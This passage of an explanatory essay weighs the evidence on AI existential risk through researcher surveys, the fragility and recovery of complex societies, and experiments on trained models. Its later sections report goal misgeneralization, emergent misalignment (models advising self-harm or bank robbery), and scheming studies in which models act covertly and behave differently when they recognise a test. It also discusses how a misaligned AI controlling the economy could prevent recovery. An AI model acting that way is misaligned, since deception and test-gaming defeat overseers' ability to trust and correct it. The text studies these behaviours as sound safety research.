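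The totals of 38 and 32 are less reliable than the individual arguments. Both of the models that proposed mechanisms supported only about 74% of those in the final list on existential risk, and grouping the arguments more finely or more loosely would change the totals. One of the 38 optimistic mechanisms is that people warn about AI because it threatens their status as the cleverest people around, which wouldn't make AI safer even if it were true.

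### What AI researchers expect

In a 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers directly how likely they thought different outcomes were (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The 2,778 respondents had all published in leading AI conferences or journals. They divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

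About 68% thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of those who leaned towards bad outcomes gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Many researchers can evidently imagine a catastrophe and take it seriously without expecting it. Two of the survey's five options were good and two were bad. Tversky and Koehler's results suggest that the answers would have looked more pessimistic if one option had been good and four had been bad.

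AI Impacts, which runs these surveys, questioned researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the researchers put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 18.3% on average. The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

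More respondents worried about harms they had already seen than about new ones. Looking 30 years ahead, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information, such as faked videos. Only 46% had that much concern about powerful AI with badly set goals. People who judge by what comes easily to mind would answer this way, but so would careful people who think existing problems are more likely to continue than new ones are to appear.

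Wording also made a large difference. The median researcher thought there was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so it is hard to see how both answers could be right, and AI Impacts doesn't know why they differ by 56 years. If wording can move a forecast that far, the figures for extinction may also depend a good deal on the wording of the question.

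The sample is another reason for caution. About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and 1,580 answers remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less. The answers are also nearly two years old, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a newer but much smaller survey, in which the website Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. About 49% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, 19% somewhat bad and 10% extremely bad.

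*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard University put the chance of extinction or severe loss of power at about 50% on average before it began, compared with an average of 16% among researchers in the 2023 survey. The attendees had probably spent more time than most people imagining the end of humanity, and Carroll's experiments suggest that this could have raised their estimates. But they may also have come because they were already worried.

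## How fragile complex societies are, in models and in history

People disagree about AI partly because they disagree about how easily the modern world could break. Research is a better guide to this than what comes easily to mind. Ecologists and economists have worked out conditions under which large systems fail, and engineers and historians have studied real failures and what followed.

### Backup suppliers

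Suppose a society has 100 needs, and each has a single supplier that delivers 99% of the time. If the suppliers are independent, they meet all hundred needs only about 37% of the time, as in the earlier example of the hundred preconditions. Now give each need a second independent supplier. A need goes unmet only when both of its suppliers fail, which has a chance of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The probability that the society meets all its needs is then

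0.9999^100 ≈ 0.99

Adding one backup for each need cut the chance of a shortage from 63% to 1%. A long list of needs is therefore weak evidence of fragility unless we also know how many ways there are to meet each one.

Backups do much less good when they fail together. Suppose that a common cause, such as a flood that reaches both factories, disables both suppliers of any given need 0.5% of the time. The probability becomes

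(0.995 × 0.9999)^100 ≈ 0.60

and a third supplier on the same flood plain would raise it only to 61%. Moving one of the factories to higher ground would do far more. If that cut the chance of a shared failure to 0.05%, the society would meet all its needs about 94% of the time.

These figures assume that a separate flood affects each need. If a single event instead disabled every supplier of every need 0.5% of the time, the society would meet all its needs 98.5% of the time, but during the event all hundred would go unmet at once. On average, about half a need goes unmet in both cases. A society that can cope with any one shortage is safer with separate floods. A misaligned AI that controlled the whole economy would be more like the single event.

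### Size and stability

The parts of a society also affect each other, which a list of needs leaves out. A list of the species in an ecosystem has the same gap. In 1972, Robert May showed that ecosystems with many highly connected species are not necessarily more stable than simple ones, contrary to what ecologists had generally believed.

May considered a large ecosystem in balance, whose species affect each other at random. It is almost certain to be stable if

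σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certain to be unstable if σ√(SC) is greater than 1. Here S is the number of species, C is the chance that one species directly affects another, and σ is the typical strength of those effects (the standard deviation of numbers that average zero). May measured this strength against each species' own tendency to return to its usual numbers, which he set at 1. "Stable" means that the ecosystem goes back to its balance after a small disturbance.

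For example, if σ is 0.5 and C is 0.1, the limit is 40 species. Adding species or connections takes the ecosystem past the limit. Halving the strength of the effects raises the limit to 160.

*Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), a theoretical review, connects this result to a theorem about large tables of random numbers. A table of each species' effects on every other has eigenvalues, numbers that describe how quickly disturbances grow or die away. A disturbance dies away if the real part of its eigenvalue is negative. In a large random ecosystem, the eigenvalues fill a circle centred on −1 with radius σ√(SC). If the radius exceeds 1, the circle extends past zero, and some small disturbance will grow.

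Real species don't affect each other at random. Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, calculated the limit on σ√(SC) when every connected pair is a predator and its prey. The limit rises from 1 to about 2.75, so the example ecosystem could have about 300 species instead of 40. It rises because more rabbits lead to more foxes, which bring the number of rabbits back down. If the species in each connected pair instead either compete or help each other, the limit falls to about 0.61, which allows only 14 species. The individual effects are equally strong in all three cases and differ only in their arrangement.

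More realistic food webs were less stable than this simple pattern of predators and prey. In one set of simulations, random ecosystems were usually stable with up to 72 species, and predator-prey ecosystems with up to 482. When Allesina and Tang arranged the predators and prey according to a standard model of who eats whom, the limit fell to 202 species. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from the drop, because they kept the average strength of species' effects on each other the same, whereas in nature an animal that eats many kinds of prey usually affects each of them less.

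May's result that nearly all large systems put together at random are unstable resembles the counting arguments about AI. But the ecosystems we see are not random picks, because an unstable one tends to lose species until it settles into a state that lasts. Similarly, economies lose firms that can't survive ordinary setbacks. An unstable system also moves away from its present balance without necessarily collapsing, and may reach another balance.

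Allesina and Tang point out that their formulas apply to any system of differential equations at equilibrium. But a growing economy full of people who plan ahead may not be at equilibrium in that sense, and nobody knows what σ would be for a whole society. The formulas also cover only small disturbances, so a large one could still destabilize a society that passed May's test. May's result does refute the idea that adding connections always makes a system safer.

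### Supply chains that fail suddenly

A factory that lacks one essential part may have to stop, and then its customers lack a part too. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) models how far such failures spread. In the model, each firm needs m different inputs and has n possible suppliers for each. Each link between a firm and a supplier works with probability x, and might fail because of a strike, a late delivery or a misunderstanding about an order.

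Suppose that each firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each, and let r be the share of firms that can produce. A given supplier is useful only if it can produce and the link to it works, which has a probability of xr. Both suppliers of an input let the firm down with a probability of (1 − xr)², so the firm gets that input with a probability of 1 − (1 − xr)². It needs both inputs, so we have to square this. In a very long supply chain, a firm is in the same position as its suppliers, so the same r must appear on both sides:

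r = (1 − (1 − xr)²)²

The solutions behave strangely as the links get weaker.

| Chance that each link works | Share of firms that can produce |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 97% |
| 85% | 86% |
| 84.375% (27/32) | 79% |
| Anything lower | 0% |

Elliott and colleagues call this drop a precipice. They report that just above it, more than 70% of firms can produce, and solving the equation gives 64/81, or about 79%, at the edge. Below the edge, each failure leaves firms further down the chain with fewer suppliers, and production can't stay at any level above zero.

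The precipice exists because firms need more than one input. If each firm needed a single input and had two possible suppliers, production would shrink gradually and reach zero only when half the links failed. Extra suppliers move the precipice to a lower value of x but don't remove it.

One might expect firms to keep well away from such an edge. In the model they often don't. Stronger links cost money, and a firm chooses how much to spend by looking at its own profits, although its reliability also helps firms further down the chain. Very productive economies still end up at a safe distance, and very unproductive ones make nothing at all. In between is a whole range of economies in which firms spend just enough to sit at the edge. A planner who cared about everybody's welfare would never choose to be there. (Elliott and colleagues proved this for firms that need at least three inputs, and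 their numerical results suggest that it also holds for two.)

One of their examples of a failure that spread is the 1998 strikes at two General Motors parts plants, which led to the closure of 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants and cost the company $2.83 billion in earnings. But in the model, a small weakening of all links at once is more dangerous than any single strike. A credit shortage, an epidemic or a backlog in the courts that enforce contracts could cause such a weakening.

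The sudden fall to zero occurs only in the limit of extremely long chains. If links work 83% of the time, just below the threshold, the formula still gives about 78% of firms producing after ten stages of specialised production, 55% after twenty and about 4% after twenty-six. Many products have fewer than ten such stages, so for them the share of firms producing falls more gradually as links become less reliable.

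The model also assumes that firms can't find new suppliers or change their products while the shock lasts. In practice, some firms have inventory to draw on and others improvise. The COVID-19 pandemic weakened a great many supply links in 2020, yet world output fell by only about 3% that year, and most people in rich countries could still buy food. Governments spent heavily to keep firms in business, so the pandemic didn't test supply networks alone, but a society's ability to respond is part of what makes it robust.

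### Can careful people prevent disasters?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts are tightly linked and also interact in ways nobody expects.

Perrow's best-known example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. When the main pumps stopped, the backup pumps started as they should, but somebody had left valves closed, which blocked the water from all of them. A relief valve then stuck open, although the control panel suggested that it had shut. The operators thought there was too much water in the reactor, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Perrow concluded that adding safety devices can make a system more dangerous, because each is one more part that can interact with the others.

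In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that seemed to prove him wrong. They studied air traffic control and American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded, moving deck. Serious accidents were rarer than the danger of the work would suggest. Crews trained constantly, several people watched each step, and even the most junior sailor on deck could halt a landing.

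Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). There had been no accidental nuclear war, as the Berkeley researchers might have predicted, but Sagan found a worrying number of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a military base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, apparently a bear, that was climbing the fence, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had begun.

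The two theories conflict less than they seem to, because accidents can be both inevitable and rare. But carrier crews become reliable by landing planes thousands of times and learning from their mistakes. Barnett and colleagues disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether AI developers will get enough practice of this kind.

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, soldiers or canals. In his account, the first additions bring large benefits, but later ones take more resources and achieve less. Eventually a society uses so much to maintain itself that it has little left for emergencies, and it collapses after a drought or invasion it would once have survived.

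The late Roman Empire is one of Tainter's main cases. Emperors paid for a larger army partly by putting less silver in the coins. The main silver coin was almost pure under Augustus, but by about AD 270 its successor contained less than 5% silver. Higher taxes drove some farmers off their land, and Tainter thinks that by the end many people had little reason to defend the empire.

His account offers less hope than Perrow's, because the remedies the Berkeley researchers admired add more of the complexity that he thinks wears societies out. But he doesn't show that returns on complexity must always fall. New sources of energy and new knowledge can raise them again, as coal did for industrial Britain. His theory is also hard to test, because almost any collapse can look like the result of too much complexity in hindsight, and researchers have no agreed way to measure a society's complexity or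 the benefits of that complexity.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity. It was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, an information page from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation, reports that generators supplying 355 megawatts in Granada disconnected at 12:32:57 Spanish time. Nineteen seconds later, another 727 megawatts were lost in Badajoz, and a second after that, 928 more across five provinces. By 12:33:21, the ordinary power lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. ENTSO-E's first chronology (2025) put the complete collapse at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the start.

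This blackout began with too much voltage, whereas most large blackouts begin with too little power. Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets dangerously high. Many of the generators that disconnected had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, so their disconnection pushed it higher and made more generators disconnect.

As the grid's frequency fell, automatic safeguards worked as intended and cut off customers to reduce demand. This is the right response to a shortage of power, but it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Operators could have lowered the voltage by connecting more shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, and 42% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was not in use. But staff had to switch the reactors on by hand, and there wasn't time. Operators had disconnected some of them earlier that day because the voltage was too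 low during a series of swings in the grid. The measures that calmed those swings had also raised the voltage, although it stayed within the permitted range.

Consistent with Perrow's account of accidents, the investigators found no single root cause, only a combination of factors that were mostly harmless by themselves. But ENTSO-E (2026) says that engineers can already build the solutions it recommends. People may therefore be able to prevent a similar blackout, even though nobody foresaw this one.

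The loss of electricity was itself a shared cause of other failures. Digi24's *Autoritatea spaniolă pentru concurenţă, primele concluzii în legătură cu pana de curent*, a Romanian news report, lists failures of the internet, mobile networks, traffic lights and bank terminals. People carrying cash could still pay, but a second card was no help because it relied on the same terminals as the first.

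Recovery began within minutes. By 12:44 a line from France was working again, and by 13:04 so was the link to Morocco. Hydroelectric stations that can start without outside power then helped engineers restore one area after another. Portugal's two such stations started successfully only at 16:11 and 17:26, after failed attempts. The Portuguese transmission grid was complete again at 00:22 and the Spanish one at about 04:00. Restoring the Spanish grid took roughly 2,000 times as long as losing it, but still less than 16 hours.

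Luck and outside help played a part in the recovery. ENTSO-E's *Iberian black out* (2025) credits the operators' preparation and the support of their French and Moroccan counterparts, whose own grids were intact. Spain's regulator, the CNMC, later agreed that the recovery was "swift and effective". But *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the CNMC also found that nobody had ever tested the whole recovery procedure, and that some of the power stations in the plan were unavailable when needed, so engineers had to use others.

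Constant drills on an aircraft carrier are meant to expose this kind of weakness. In *A World of Views*, an essay on the future of intelligence, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) compare such weaknesses to an injury. Someone who protects a painful limb for too long may lose its normal range of movement and become easier to injure again. Similarly, the operators of a grid that never goes down get little practice in restarting it.

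Assigning blame has taken much longer than restoring the power. In April 2026 the CNMC opened nearly 100 proceedings against companies in the electricity sector. It called the blackout's origin "multifactorial" and said that a company that broke the rules had not necessarily caused it (González, 2026, *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*). In December, El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that the regulator had calculated the first fines, for minor infringements. Only three of the proceedings concerned very serious infringements.

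The blackout therefore supports both sides. A modern system serving tens of millions of people failed in less than half a minute and was working again the next morning. The automatic disconnections that spread the failure also protected generators from damage, so engineers could restart most of the equipment without repairing it. Large transformers can take more than a year to replace, and a disaster that destroyed hundreds of them would cause an outage lasting far longer than the fuel in hospitals' emergency generators.

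### Cities that came back

Japan's cities suffered much worse physical damage in the Second World War. American bombers attacked 66 of them and destroyed almost half of the buildings in those cities. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2002) used the bombing to test how long a disaster's effects last. They found that a city's long-run size was "robust even to large temporary shocks". Most of the bombed cities regained their former rank by size within about 15 years.

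Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, found that Hiroshima's layout of busy and quiet districts had largely returned within five years of the atomic bomb. They explain this by the advantages of being near other people and businesses. A shopkeeper will go back to the old centre if she expects customers and other shops to go back too. But their model also has an equilibrium in which the centre never recovers, because everyone expects the others to stay away and so has good reason to stay away too. Recovery therefore depended on shared expectations as well as on geography.

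According to the article *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, the firebombing of Tokyo had modest effects on local social and economic conditions, but they lasted for decades while the city as a whole grew rich. The article also warns against generalising from a few cases.

A city's place in a ranking is a narrow measure of recovery. It doesn't reflect the hundreds of thousands of people who died, because newcomers can restore a city's population. Cities also don't always recover so quickly. Rome had about a million inhabitants at its height and perhaps 30,000 in the sixth century, and it did not reach a million again until the 1930s. Rome had lost the empire that fed it, whereas Japan's cities had lost buildings and people but were still surrounded by a country with farms, trained workers and a functioning government.

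### Why states end, and who survives

Historians can name hundreds of states that no longer exist. In "The Vulnerability of Aging States" (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied how long such states lasted, using statistical methods from medical research on death. They found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. If states ended purely by chance, the risk would not rise with age.

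Tainter's theory predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that his explanation is right. A state might also weaken with age because its farmers exhaust the soil or because its rulers take an ever larger share of the wealth. The states in the study were all premodern, so they had neither modern medicine nor nuclear weapons. The end of a state is also not always a disaster for its people. After a conquest, most farmers may plant the same crops the next spring and pay taxes to the new ruler.

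Luke Kemp, who worked on that study, goes further in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He calls a society a "Goliath" if some people dominate others by controlling food, weapons and land. He thinks growing inequality makes such societies brittle, as elites compete with each other and take more from everyone else. Their collapse often freed ordinary people from taxes and forced labour, and skeletons suggest that people in much of Europe grew taller after the Western Roman Empire fell. This shows that the loss of a complex state can leave many people alive and well fed, though it doesn't prove that collapse was good for people overall, since some died in the wars and famines that came with it.

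Kemp doesn't expect a modern collapse to be so mild. A Roman farmer could keep farming without Rome, but most people now could not feed themselves if shops and power stations closed. There are also thousands of nuclear weapons, and today's states are connected closely enough for one crisis to reach most of them. In the past, when one state fell, others still had their crops, books and skills. Tainter thought that any future collapse would have to be global, because neighbours or international lenders would support or absorb a single failing state. Somalia had no effective national government for much of the 1990s, which suggests that he overstated this.

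Even a global collapse would be different from extinction. Haydn Belfield, in "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk" (2023), examines how the two are related and whether survivors could rebuild. If a disaster killed 99.9% of people now alive, about 8 million would be left, probably more than the whole human population when farming began. The survivors would also have libraries, tools and huge amounts of scrap metal.

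Those survivors might still fail to rebuild an industrial society. People have already used up much of the coal and oil easiest to reach, and a few million survivors scattered around the world might be unable to maintain complicated machines. But humans lived without industry for nearly all of their history. A collapse would therefore lead to extinction only if something else then killed the survivors or stopped them from having children.

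### When the cause persists

In nearly all these recoveries, the cause of the damage had stopped. The voltage in the Spanish grid didn't rise again each time engineers reconnected a town. The United States stopped bombing Japan in August 1945 and then sent it food and other aid.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a disaster destroys 90% of what a society has, and that each year people restore a tenth of whatever is still missing. After 20 years they are back to about 89% of where they started. Now suppose that the cause doesn't go away. Each year people restore a share a of what is missing, and the cause destroys a share b of what exists. The society then settles at a level of

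a / (a + b)

If a continuing cause destroys 10% of what a society has each year, and people rebuild 10% of what is missing, the society stays at half its former level. If the cause destroys 40% a year and people rebuild at the same rate as before, the society stays at 20% of its former level, and waiting longer doesn't help.

An intelligent cause could also change its methods when people began to recover. Rome defeated Carthage in 201 BC and imposed a heavy fine to be paid over 50 years. Carthage recovered so well that ten years later it offered to pay the rest at once. Many Romans saw its new wealth as a danger, which was one of the reasons Rome attacked again in 149 BC. Three years later Rome destroyed the city and sold the survivors as slaves, so Carthage's earlier recovery was a poor guide to how it would fare in the next war.

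Smallpox shows that a persistent, intelligent effort can eradicate something with a long record of survival. For thousands of years, the virus had spread again after every local setback. In 1967, an intensified international campaign began in which health workers searched for the remaining cases, went to each new outbreak, and vaccinated the people around those infected. The last natural infection was in 1977. The virus had survived in many countries at once, as people do, but this only meant that the health workers had to search in many countries.

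The comparison has limits. Unlike a virus, people can think, hide and fight back. They can also bargain with an intelligent opponent, but not with an earthquake. Most conquered peoples have survived, often because the conquerors wanted their labour and taxes. This protection would be weaker against an AI that needed neither, the situation *Gradual Disempowerment* warns about.

An AI system would also depend on electricity, cooling and computer chips, and chips come from some of the longest and most specialised supply chains. If it attacked the economy before it could replace these, it might push its own suppliers into the kind of collapse that Elliott and colleagues describe. A system that understood this would have a reason to keep the economy running, which would give people time to notice what it was doing and respond. But this protection would disappear once automated mines, factories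 and power stations could supply each other. Even before then, needing the economy would not give the system a reason to leave people in charge.

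## What trained AI systems show about hitting the target

How an AI system would use control of the economy depends on its goals, which developers shape mainly through training. Training can turn a very rare kind of system into the usual result, but only if it earns more reward than the alternatives. Researchers have tested this on real systems, from AIs that play simple video games to commercial models.

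### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an AI agent to play the game, rewarding it only for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

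They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the one it was supposed to learn. They think it may be more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, which causes accidents, because a skilled agent can make a lot of progress toward the wrong goal.

The researchers had rewarded exactly what they wanted. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, so more training on those levels would not have distinguished them. Going right was apparently easier to learn. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin on 59% of levels and a baseline agent got it on 55.5%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

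When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Developers therefore don't have to train a system on every situation it will meet, as long as they include enough cases in which pursuing the wrong goal earns it less reward.

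Other confusions were harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. It kept heading for the corner even when they varied the cheese's position nearby, until the area they varied it over was quite large. In another game, they rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was always worthwhile. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent routinely gathered all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. The larger worry is that a system might similarly come to want money or computing power for its own sake.

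These agents were tiny by today's standards, and the researchers knew which two goals to separate. A company that trains a model on human writing and judgements can't list all the goals that would earn it the same reward.

### Bad car advice and bank robbery

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a narrow change to a language model's training could have broad effects. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a small set of examples) to write computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as telling users to electrocute themselves and arguing for wiping out humanity. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. The computer scientist Aaronson writes in *The Evil Vector* that they had asked experts beforehand how surprising various results would be, and the experts agreed that this one would be extremely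 surprising.

Insecure code is one of many possible triggers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got similar results by training models on wrong advice about health, law, money and several other subjects. One model, trained only on bad advice about car maintenance, included robbing a bank among its suggestions for making money quickly. Models trained on correct advice about the same subjects did not become misaligned, so the wrong answers caused the misalignment rather than the extra training itself.

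The size of the effect varies. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad examples, and saw mild misalignment when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but with code, three-quarters of the examples needed to be insecure.

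In the trained models, many kinds of bad behaviour became more common together, which we would not have predicted by counting the possible combinations of good and bad behaviour. Suppose a model that gives bad car advice could behave well or badly on each of 20 other subjects. That allows 2^20, or about a million, combinations, and a model picked at random from them would behave badly on about half the subjects, in no particular pattern.

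Wang and colleagues think this happens because a model learns to imitate many characters from the human text it trains on. Some of these characters are villains, and a villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad car advice. Training on bad advice therefore strengthens the villain and its other habits. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest in passages quoting morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in models that had learned from bad data.

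Later work supports this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of similar patterns in four open models. They searched a million web documents for related text and found recurring stories about villains and domination. In a talk, Soligo (2025) showed that models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports had changed internally in very similar ways, and that removing one shared direction of change made them behave well again. Soligo also found that a model can learn to give bad medical advice and stay harmless otherwise. Ordinary training doesn't usually produce that result, much as it doesn't usually produce networks that memorise sums instead of learning to add.

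### How easily good behaviour comes back

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Afterward, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it instead on the same amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced this to 0.5%. Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

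Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question even this result. They trained a model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. At first, 40 good examples seemed to repair most of the damage, and the second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the repaired model again. They fine-tuned only one model and worked mostly with one dataset, so their findings don't refute Wang and colleagues, who used different data. But they do suggest that anyone who reports a rapid recovery should check whether the model has learned better values or just a different style of answer.

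A repaired model may still misbehave in situations nobody has tested. In an interview summarised by Qureshi, Owain Evans, who worked on the original study, discusses models that pass standard tests but become misaligned in particular contexts, such as a mention of the sea. His other research shows how hard it can be to know what a model is learning. A model that had learned to prefer owls wrote lists of apparently meaningless numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

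### Why both sides cite it

Emergent misalignment gives pessimists evidence that one narrow mistake in training can make a model behave badly in many other areas. A company might accidentally reward faulty code and end up with a model that gives dangerous medical advice. But the result also offers some hope, because it suggests that models learn good traits together too. Yudkowsky's examples in *Value is Fragile* each leave out one human value, as though designers had to add values one at a time. If models learn values together, developers who get some of them right may get many others without trying.

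Aaronson is hopeful, with reservations. He says that just telling present models to be good seems to more or less work, because training on human writing has taught them what people regard as good and evil. People who worried about AI used to explain why nobody could expect a machine to understand that instruction. He reports that even Yudkowsky called the result possibly the best news about alignment he had heard that year. The essay *Alignment will happen by default* goes further and argues that more training has made models both smarter and better at doing what their developers intend.

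Yudkowsky and Soares call the finding a minor positive update in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page of their book's online supplement. They think it may make weak AI systems more useful than they had expected, but they give two reasons why it would not make a superintelligence safe. First, what the model has learned as "goodness" probably differs from the real thing. The learned version might, for example, put too much weight on agreeing with most people and too little on discovering uncomfortable truths. Second, a model can understand goodness without being driven by it. Current models can sound virtuous in one conversation and do the opposite in the next, and the important thing is whatever chooses between these roles.

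Aaronson accepts part of the second point, since the models may have learned only to play good and evil characters. But the page concedes that training can get weak systems to play a good role, which a blind search through possible minds probably wouldn't find. Its objection is that the role may not last as the system becomes more capable, and experiments on today's models give little evidence either way.

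The bundle also seems looser than the phrase "good versus evil" implies. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on thirteen datasets and separately measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. Models with almost the same overall score could differ a lot in which of these behaviours they showed. Domingues and colleagues also point out that most earlier studies used fewer than about fifty questions, and that the reported rates depend on the questions, the AI model that judges the answers and the cutoff the researchers choose.

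If good traits tend to come together, multiplying their separate probabilities underestimates the chance that a model has all of them, as with the hundred preconditions. But a model that lost one good trait would then probably lose many others.

### Training models not to scheme

Emergent misalignment is usually easy to see, because a model that recommends bank robbery isn't hiding anything. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, studied something closer to Carlsmith's schemers. They looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, and found them in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*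 (2025) gives these results:

| What the researchers measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions by o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations that resemble ordinary use | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The tests of covert action covered more than 180 situations. Different researchers designed them separately from the training, so the models hadn't simply memorised the right answers. A fall from 13% to 0.4% is about five halvings, so the training did select against covert action if the test measures the right thing.

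But the models also became better at recognising that they were being tested, though OpenAI doesn't say by how much. When the researchers edited the models' written reasoning, covert actions became more common if they removed thoughts about being tested and rarer if they added them.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model acts covertly 16% of the time when it doesn't notice a test, and never when it does. If it notices 20% of tests, its measured rate is

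0.16 × 0.80 ≈ 0.13

or 13%. If training only taught it to notice 97.5% of tests, the rate would become

0.16 × 0.025 = 0.004

or 0.4%. These are o3's figures before and after training, but this model would be just as deceptive as ever when it thought nobody was looking.

The real models probably did improve, since deception also fell by more than half in conversations that resembled ordinary use. OpenAI warns that it measured this drop differently, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable, and it doesn't fully understand why this one was smaller. It also reports no evidence that the models in use at the time could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming. Both models are now more than a year old, and OpenAI expected more capable ones to be better at recognising tests.

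### AI systems that repair other AI systems

People may be able to hit a small target by removing one fault at a time, if they can find a fix for each. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI could find such fixes. They chose ten faults, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each fault, five copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed ways to retrain a small model, and tried them for up to 48 hours.

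On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

For example, a method that raised a model's honesty from 40% to 85% would close 0.45/0.60, or 75%, of the gap. Each fault had three to five tests. To require success on every test, the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests but none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%.

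The best methods reduced all ten faults, even on tests the automated researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Methods developed with only one test didn't carry over to other tests, similar to what happened when the coin was always in the same place.

The automated researchers also did better than people. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten faults, and the best automated method beat theirs on all seven. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the people had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the automated score was the best of about 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck.

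The full system also reduced some faults without removing them. In two runs on sycophancy, for instance, it closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. The target models were mostly small, and nobody checked whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

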